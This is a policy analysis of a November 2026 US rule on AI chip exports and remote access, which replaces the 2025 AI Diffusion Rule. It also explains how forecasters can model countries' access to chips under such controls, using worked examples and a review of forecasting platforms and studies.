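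#### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The most important new control concerns data centers that serve Chinese and other restricted customers over a network. Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that in 2014 BIS confirmed its earlier advice that export controls did not cover computing power provided remotely. BIS still does not treat renting out a chip as exporting it, but in 2026 it restricted the supply of chips to data centers that rent them remotely to restricted customers.

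An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose owners are based there. The requirement applies wherever the data center is, including Japan or Germany. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS decides applications case by case.

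The threshold is low enough that about 760 H100s, 333 B200s or 200 GB300s reach it. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a customer renting three full racks is over the limit. By the calculation used earlier for the country allocation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 training operations. The control therefore applies far below the scale of frontier training, to customers who mainly want to run or adapt existing models. This fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated purpose of restricting computing power for running advanced models as well as for training them.

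A provider can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings, because BIS adds up "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster explains are sites that share resources and balance their work as a single system. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping computing power for restricted customers separate from the rest. BIS's introduction to the rule is less clear about how to add up customers, since it refers in some places to one entity and in others to companies. A provider with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 700 H100s, has good reason to ask BIS before the comment period ends whether it counts them together.

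The control also applies after a sale. If a Malaysian data center buys chips for local banks and later starts renting them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original purchase. The control covers American chips built into foreign-made servers too, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply.

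Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", such as losing access to new chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. Requiring a license from now on is easier to defend than treating the same business as a past violation, which would be legally doubtful and unfair to data centers that had relied on BIS's earlier advice.

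BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. This exemption would be hard to apply in Malaysia, where DayOne was leasing data-center capacity to ByteDance. ByteDance could use thousands of rented chips to decide which videos people see without triggering the license requirement, but the data center would need a license if ByteDance used the same chips to train a language model. The operator would have to know what its customer was running, but cloud companies often don't know this and customers often don't want to tell them.

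Ownership is another weak point. A Chinese developer could rent through a new company in Singapore whose owners are hard to trace. BIS requires data centers and exporters to check direct and indirect ownership, but the control will work only as well as those checks. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule does close the legal loophole, but a customer that can hide its parent company can still get around it.

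#### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

BIS chose the five because of the risk of diversion. It calls that risk "higher-than-normal" in its summary and "unacceptable", a stricter standard, in a later passage. Bureaucracy Times criticized BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence. The case for including Malaysia and Singapore is fairly easy to make from public information, given Malaysia's chip imports, the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records, and the Megaspeed allegations. There is much less public evidence about Brazil. BIS has also published no standard that Brazil could meet to get off the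 list, which repeats one of the faults of the 2025 tiers.

Companies based in the United States, and foreign subsidiaries of American parents, do not need this license. The exporter must instead report the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, thinks this exemption gives American cloud companies a clear advantage over foreign competitors in five fast-growing markets.

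American companies have a larger advantage in some ways than they did under the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. Under that rule, an American company could have put no more than 7% of its computing power in Malaysia, a limit that no longer exists. The rule also offered universal status to companies from all 18 partner countries, while the new exclusion is only for American companies, so a Japanese cloud company expanding in Malaysia needs a license that an American competitor does not.

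The exclusion does not apply to the remote-access control. If an American cloud company in Malaysia wants to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, its supplier needs a license for that use, even though the chips could otherwise have entered Malaysia without one.

Small local buyers may be worse off than they would have been under the 2025 rule. A university in São Paulo could have ordered 100 H100s from abroad with a signed statement. BIS has now removed the exception for small orders, so the same purchase apparently needs a license unless another exception covers it. Buyers in Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, however, no longer face a country-based requirement.

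The threat of further measures may matter more than the licenses themselves. BIS announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It listed possible consequences, including restrictions on those countries' exports to the United States, new license requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system and blacklisting of the companies involved. This gives the Indian government, for example, a reason to act against smuggling before India joins the five.

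#### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, the country allocations and the list of partners. According to Gayed, it also deleted the license exceptions for Tier 1 companies and small orders and the validated end user system for data centers. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS replaced the worldwide requirement by restoring the older license requirements for three country groups, which cover countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology and countries under arms embargoes. Exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia therefore still need licenses, as they did before 2025.

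BIS withdrew the control on exporting model weights, including the provision that extended it to models trained abroad on American chips, and did not replace it. An American developer can again send a closed model's weights to a Brazilian bank without a license, subject to the general rules on military uses and blacklisted buyers. The administration has tightened limits on renting chips to Chinese companies while removing the only specific control on exporting models trained on such chips.

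BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that the new controls depend on. One is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which lets BIS attach conditions to a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia. The other is the license exception for manufacturing, which the AI Diffusion Rule introduced (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*). The exception is more useful now that BIS requires licenses for exports to Malaysia and Thailand, where factories handle many electronics for other markets.

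Another change affects companies that design their own chips. A factory making an advanced processor must presume that the processor is a controlled AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the factory can show otherwise. For example, an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has no high-bandwidth memory and fewer transistors than a set limit, which ArentFox Schiff gives as 35 billion for exports in 2027. BIS no longer allows some of these exceptions for designers in places that need a license for AI chips. A chip-design startup in Singapore may therefore have more trouble getting its products made, even if they have nothing to do with AI.

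### The two designs compared

Both rules rely on TPP, country lists and the location of a company's headquarters, but they use them differently.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit controlled | Chips exported, added up by country and by company in TPP; model weights | Chips exported; computing power rented to restricted customers, in TPP |
| Countries | A license for every country, with broad exceptions for the US and 18 partners | Licenses for arms-embargoed countries and Macau, other countries of concern, and five named countries |
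| Main thresholds | 790 million TPP per Tier 2 country; 26.9 million per small buyer each year; up to 5,064 million per national validated end user | 12 million TPP for serving restricted customers from one data center or a linked group; no national caps |
| Role of headquarters | Separated companies from Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3 | Restricts companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau; exempts American companies from the license for the five countries |
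| Remote access | Permission needed in some cases to train controlled models; running models unrestricted | License needed above the threshold for training or running models, except recommender systems |
| Model weights | License for closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, with exemptions | No specific control |

The 2025 rule required permission for every large export, with exceptions for countries and companies that BIS trusted. The 2026 rule allows exports unless the destination, the owner or the remote customer is on a list. This means much less work for exporters to most of the world, but it also gives BIS less information, because it will receive no applications for large orders in countries it does not yet consider a problem. If smugglers move from Malaysia to India, BIS will have to notice the move before it can add India to the list.

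Country groups survived mainly as lists of countries of concern. Tier 3 is almost unchanged, since it came from an older list that BIS still uses. The list of 18 partners is gone, and Japan and Portugal now have the same default treatment. The old middle tier has split into the five countries with new license requirements, others such as the UAE whose requirements date from 2023, and a large remainder that can buy chips freely. Where a company is headquartered matters as much as before if it is Chinese, but among other companies only American ownership now brings a formal advantage.

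## Using country tiers in forecasts

Forecasters can infer little from a country's tier under the AI Diffusion Rule alone, because Tier 2 included both Malaysia, with its huge data centers, and countries with hardly any advanced chips. The provisions behind the tiers are more useful, and forecasters can turn them into four variables: a country's legal group, its permitted computing power, whether it may hold frontier model weights, and its access to models through APIs. They also need to estimate the probability that the rule applies.

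### Four variables for each country

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how many advanced chips Poland will have at the end of 2027. She first has to decide whether to count licensed, installed, owned, rented or diverted chips, and she chooses installed chips.

She then looks up the legal group. Poland was not one of the 18 partners and is not in Country Group D:5, so it was in Tier 2. That label covers Polish-owned companies, but a French or Chinese company operating in Warsaw needs a separate entry because of the headquarters test.

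A forecaster calculates permitted computing power, in H100-equivalents, by adding up the amounts allowed through each route into Poland. Ordinary licenses would have allowed 50,000 by default, and each small buyer could have added 1,700 a year. Validated end users (VEUs) could have brought in far more, but only with approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so she has to make an assumption about approvals. Under the regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a company refused VEU status could still have applied for ordinary licenses, but it would then have competed with other buyers for Poland's 50,000.

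Permission to hold frontier weights was closer to a yes or no, but it also depended on who owned the company, so two companies in the same city could get different answers. All of these companies could use the models through an API.

For locally owned companies, the rule as BIS wrote it gives these values:

| Variable | France | Poland | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal group | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
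| Permitted computing power | No country cap | 50,000 H100-equivalents under ordinary licenses, plus other routes | Presumption of denial |
| Frontier weights | Allowed, with security conditions | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Models through APIs | No new limit | No new limit | No new limit |

The variables need separate values because they can change at different times and in opposite directions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to send H200-class chips to China case by case, but China stayed in Country Group D:5, so a dataset that recorded only the tier would not show the change. In November 2026, BIS dropped the control on weights and introduced a license requirement for chips going to Malaysia.

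Combining access to chips, weights and APIs into a single score would also hide differences in what countries can do. If each counted for one point, a country with chips and API access but no weights would score two, the same as a country with chips and weights but no API access. Yet forecasts of how many people use the best American chatbots should be very different for the two countries.

Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* divides access into hardware, remote use of computing power and model weights. Renting chips is separate from API access, so a forecaster studying Chinese developers needs a fifth variable for chip rental.

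### A worked example

The country's figures in this example are invented. Companies in a Tier 2 country want 200,000 H100-equivalents installed by the end of 2026, and the country can spare 105 megawatts for them. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the analysis of computing power behind the "AI 2027" scenario, projects that a data center will need about 700 watts per H100-equivalent in 2026. At that rate, 105 megawatts is enough for 150,000.

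The rule's routes allow 110,000: 50,000 under ordinary licenses, 10,000 through small orders and 50,000 in an American cloud company's data center.

| Limit | H100-equivalents (invented) |
|---|---|
| Demand | 200,000 |
| Electricity | 150,000 |
| The rule's routes | 110,000 |

The country can install only as many chips as the lowest limit allows:

If the rule applies: min(200,000, 150,000, 110,000) = 110,000

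If it does not: min(200,000, 150,000) = 150,000

The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule applies, so the mean is:

0.3 × 110,000 + 0.7 × 150,000 = 138,000

The forecaster should report both branches, a 30% chance of 110,000 chips and a 70% chance of 150,000, and not only the mean of 138,000. The country won't have 138,000 chips in either case. A reader who sees only the mean and wants to know whether the country will have more than 145,000 will probably conclude that it won't, although the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that it will.

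If she has to give one number, the best choice depends on the scoring rule. The mean, 138,000, is off by 16,800 on average, while 150,000 is off by 12,000. The mean does better if the rule squares the errors, which penalizes large misses more heavily.

In this example, removing the rule would give the country 40,000 more chips, not the full 90,000 of unmet demand, because it would run out of electricity. If it had electricity for only 100,000 chips, the rule would make no difference. More efficient chips would increase the rule's effect. Dean expects the power requirement to fall to 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027. The same 105 megawatts could then run about 191,000 chips, and the rule would reduce the country's total by about 81,000.

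Real inputs are uncertain, and using their averages can make the forecast too high. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 100,000 or 300,000 chips, so its average is still 200,000. In the low case, the country installs only 100,000 chips regardless of the rule. In the high case, electricity or the rule still limits the total, so the mean number installed falls from 138,000 to 119,000.

The branch without the rule may still include export controls. CSET's *Government Updates* noted in May 2025 that the United States would still control chip exports to more than 40 countries under earlier rules. In that branch, the forecaster could leave out the licensing limit for Poland, but she would have to estimate how many licenses Washington would grant for the United Arab Emirates.

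### Three questions about the rule's end

To put a probability on the rule applying, the forecaster has to say what "applying" means. "Will the rule be rescinded by the end of 2025?" sounds clear, but it has at least three versions with different answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will BIS announce by 31 December 2025 that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule? | Yes | BIS announced this on 13 May 2025 |
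| On 31 December 2025, will BIS have a policy of not enforcing the rule? | Yes | BIS adopted the policy in the same announcement and did not reverse it |
| Will BIS remove the rule's country allocations from the regulations by 31 December 2025? | No | BIS removed them on 19 November 2026 |

Someone who predicted all these events correctly could therefore still get the original question wrong, depending on what its author meant. This confusion is common. In the background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), a question for a public forecasting crowd, the organizers wrote first that the Trump administration had rescinded the rule in May, and later that it had not completed the formal rescission.

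Good evidence supports the third answer. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still has all 19 paragraphs of conditions for VEUs. The Federal Register's entry for the original rule (BIS, 2025) could not have settled the question, because it lists only a spring 2025 plan to repeal the rule, titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

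Forecasters also need to choose carefully which source decides the answer. The planned repeal had the regulatory number 0694-AJ90, but Gayed gives 0694-AK50 for the rule that carried it out, so someone watching only the old number could have missed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release on the new rule, dated 15 November 2026, doesn't mention the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS filed the new rule for public inspection on 16 November, and the repeal took effect on 19 November. The answer to a question with a deadline of 17 November could therefore depend on whether it asked about issuing the repeal or removing the AI Diffusion Rule's text.

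The question should also name a provision, such as the country allocations, to avoid disputes over the answer. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed most of the rule but not all of it, so people could still argue over the answer to "Will BIS remove the rule?"

Enforcement matters most for a forecast of chip shipments, but the rule's text also affected the chance that the caps would return. Until November 2026, BIS could in principle have restored the caps by announcing that it would enforce them. Now it would have to issue a new rule.

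Policy could also have changed to something in between. A few days before the May 2025 announcement, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a scenario in which the administration replaced the rule with a simpler, stronger version. A forecaster at the time should have included this as a third branch, with its own chip limits and a probability well above zero.

### What forecasting platforms asked

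At least one platform, Manifold, had a direct question on the rule. In *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* (2025), people traded with play money on whether the administration would keep the core of the rule through July 2025. An early price implied a 66% chance, which had fallen to 3% shortly before the market closed. The market's creator resolved it as No on 2 August.

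These probabilities are weak evidence of how well people can forecast export controls. Traders had staked only a few hundred units of play money when the probability was 66%, and by the time it reached 3%, BIS had already announced that it would not enforce the rule. The question was well worded, however, because a large reduction in enforcement counted as a failure to maintain the controls. The creator could therefore settle the market without deciding whether BIS had formally repealed anything.

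The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) collected forecasts of whether broad new controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights would take effect between May and December 2025. The crowd's final forecast was 5%, and no such controls took effect. This is weak evidence of foresight because little time remained for a new rule by then.

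That question also had a flaw, though it never came up. Its title was about new or expanded controls, but its criteria included any "expansion or modification" of the control on weights. If BIS had repealed that control in December 2025, someone could have argued that the repeal was a modification and the answer was Yes, even though the policy had been loosened.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative later asked about controls aimed at frontier AI development by 31 July 2026, and counted a rule as implemented from its effective date even if enforcement came later. By that standard, BIS implemented the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, though by Manifold's standard the administration had failed to maintain it by August. Both standards are reasonable, but a forecaster who combined the two sets of probabilities would be mixing forecasts of different events.

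Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* included a question on whether the United States would restrict the use of generative AI through APIs before 2026. At the end of 2024, forecasters gave a 35% chance to restrictions on some entities, about 12% to restrictions on up to 99 countries and 4% to restrictions on 100 or more. A few weeks later, BIS put nearly every country under new chip controls but did not restrict API access. A forecaster who had used one probability for "AI restrictions on most countries" would have been badly wrong about either chips or API access.

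Countries in the same tier can behave differently. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked which countries would announce that they were joining at least some of the controls. The crowd's final forecast was 51% for Japan and 12% each for the Netherlands and South Korea. Japan and the Netherlands joined and South Korea did not, but BIS later put all three in Tier 1.

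### How published studies grouped countries

Dean's compute forecast for "AI 2027" uses the same unit as the rule, TPP, and converts it into H100-equivalents. Rather than use the rule's country tiers, it divides the world's AI computing power among named companies, the rest of the United States, China's four largest technology companies and the rest of the world. Dean expected the total to grow from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

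His "rest of the world" category combines Tier 1 countries such as Japan with Tier 2 countries such as Malaysia and Kenya. Companies in this category owned 9% of the total at the end of 2024. He expected their share to fall to 5% by the end of 2027, even as the amount they owned grew from about 765,000 H100-equivalents to 5 million. The Tier 2 caps could still have limited some countries, even though 100 default allocations would also add up to 5 million, because each country had its own allocation and Malaysia, for example, could not have used what Kenya left unused.

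To account for who uses the chips, Dean assumed that Chinese developers used about half of the computing power owned by the rest of the world, because so much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore. That half would have been roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and a forecast based on tiers would have counted it as Tier 2 computing power. The figure of one half is a judgment, and Dean labeled this part of his work as uncertain.

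He assumed that US export controls would stay poorly enforced. This keeps the model simple, but a reader can't tell how the result would change under strict enforcement. His forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026 also looks too low, since Epoch AI's data implied about 44 million by July.

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a July 2025 study for CNAS, Egan used the rule mainly as evidence of American intentions. She noted that it had been rescinded but argued that it had shown other countries that Washington was willing and able to control their access to computing power. On this view, the rule could affect a country's plans even after the caps had gone, for example by making its government look for suppliers outside the United States. A forecasting variable that drops to zero in May 2025 would leave out this effect.

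Egan picked out six priority partners in three pairs, based on their strategic importance, their need for computing power and how closely they might align with the United States:

- The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where she wanted safeguards to keep the Gulf from overtaking the United States in computing power.
- Brazil and India, which she considered emerging technology economies that the United States could draw closer through agreements made for each country.
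- Australia and the United Kingdom, which she wanted as trusted partners at the frontier.

The first four countries were all in Tier 2. Her pairs are more informative for a forecaster because they separate countries that can afford frontier data centers from countries whose main attraction is a large market. But she offered them as recommendations about whom to work with, without probabilities or chip counts.

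She also cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. If the trend held, it would halve four and a half times over the three years of the country allocation, so 50,000 H100s at the end of 2027 could train a model that would have needed more than a million at the start of 2025. A forecaster should therefore not treat a fixed chip limit as a fixed limit on what a country's developers can build.

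### When policy follows the chips

BIS chose the tiers partly in response to the spread of AI, which is the very thing a forecaster might use the tiers to explain. One criterion for Tier 1 was an ecosystem that encouraged companies to use advanced AI, so Tier 1 countries would probably have gained more chips than most countries even without the rule. In November 2026, BIS required licenses for Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion. A researcher who looked only at the data might see chip imports boom in countries with license requirements and conclude that the requirements caused the boom.

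Harithas described the caps as a response to leakage. The United States could not police every buyer, so it tried to reduce the surplus of chips that might end up in China. Large buyers can also get the policy changed, as the UAE did when it negotiated for 500,000 chips a year.

The invented country shows how large the error can be. Imagine many such countries, half with demand for 100,000 H100-equivalents and half with demand for 300,000. The governments of high-demand countries bargain hard, so the rule applies to only 10% of those countries, compared with 50% of the others. On average, countries under the rule have about 30,000 fewer chips than the rest. But the rule itself would reduce the average country's total by only 20,000. The other 10,000 arises because countries under the rule already wanted fewer chips on average.

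This problem is less serious if the goal is only to predict the total. Allowing for the bargaining raises the mean forecast from 119,000 to 123,000, which is small compared with the uncertainty about demand. Tiers are therefore safer to use as one input to a forecast than as evidence of the effects of export controls.

### Countries or companies

Tier 2 countries vary widely, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia as Rhodium Group described it, which is a good reason to use a continuous measure instead of tiers. One simple version is the computing power a country is permitted divided by what it would install without the rule. A ratio below one means the rule holds the country back. If Malaysia, a Tier 2 country, had been limited to its ordinary allocation, its Nusajaya data center alone would have brought the ratio down to about 0.18 in January 2026. In another Tier 2 country that wanted only 500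 chips, the ratio would have been 100, and a forecaster could ignore the rule.

This measure is weakest in its denominator, because nobody can observe how many chips a country would install without a limit. Announced projects overstate that number, and installed chips understate it if the country is short of electricity. Dividing by population is easier but can mislead, although it ranks India and Malta correctly. The default allocation would have been about 35 H100s per million people in India and roughly 90,000 per million in Malta, and India was far more likely to reach its limit.

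Companies may be a better unit for forecasts than countries. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) argued that BIS designed the rule to favor Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign cloud providers and smaller rivals from Tier 2. The percentage limits for universal VEUs support forecasting by company, because Brazil's permitted computing power would have risen whenever an American cloud company expanded at home, even if nothing changed in Brazil.

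Steptoe calculated that the chips one company could have in one country as a national VEU would use at most 0.2 gigawatts in 2027. It is fairer to compare this with a single large site such as Colossus 2, which uses a little under 1 gigawatt, about five times as much, than with worldwide demand, as Steptoe did. Its comparison was with the 68 gigawatts of extra demand that Goldman Sachs predicted for AI data centers around the world, which is 340 times as much.

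The three approaches have different strengths:

| | Country tiers | Computing power by country | Company-level tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Published legal lists | Trade records and data on clusters | Chip sales, company accounts and announced projects |
| Most useful for | Finding out who needs a license | Finding out whether a limit would hold a country back | Predicting who will build the next large clusters |
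| Main weakness | Tier 2 is too mixed | Large errors for small countries | Often doesn't show where the chips are |
| When it changes | When BIS changes the rules | Continuously | Continuously |

The best way to start a forecast of Malaysia's installed chips in 2027 is to track individual companies, because a few of them will decide most of the total. The forecaster can list the sites these companies have announced, estimate how much electricity each site will get, and check which owners need a license under the November 2026 rule. If a site will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, the forecast needs a separate branch for the remote-access license.
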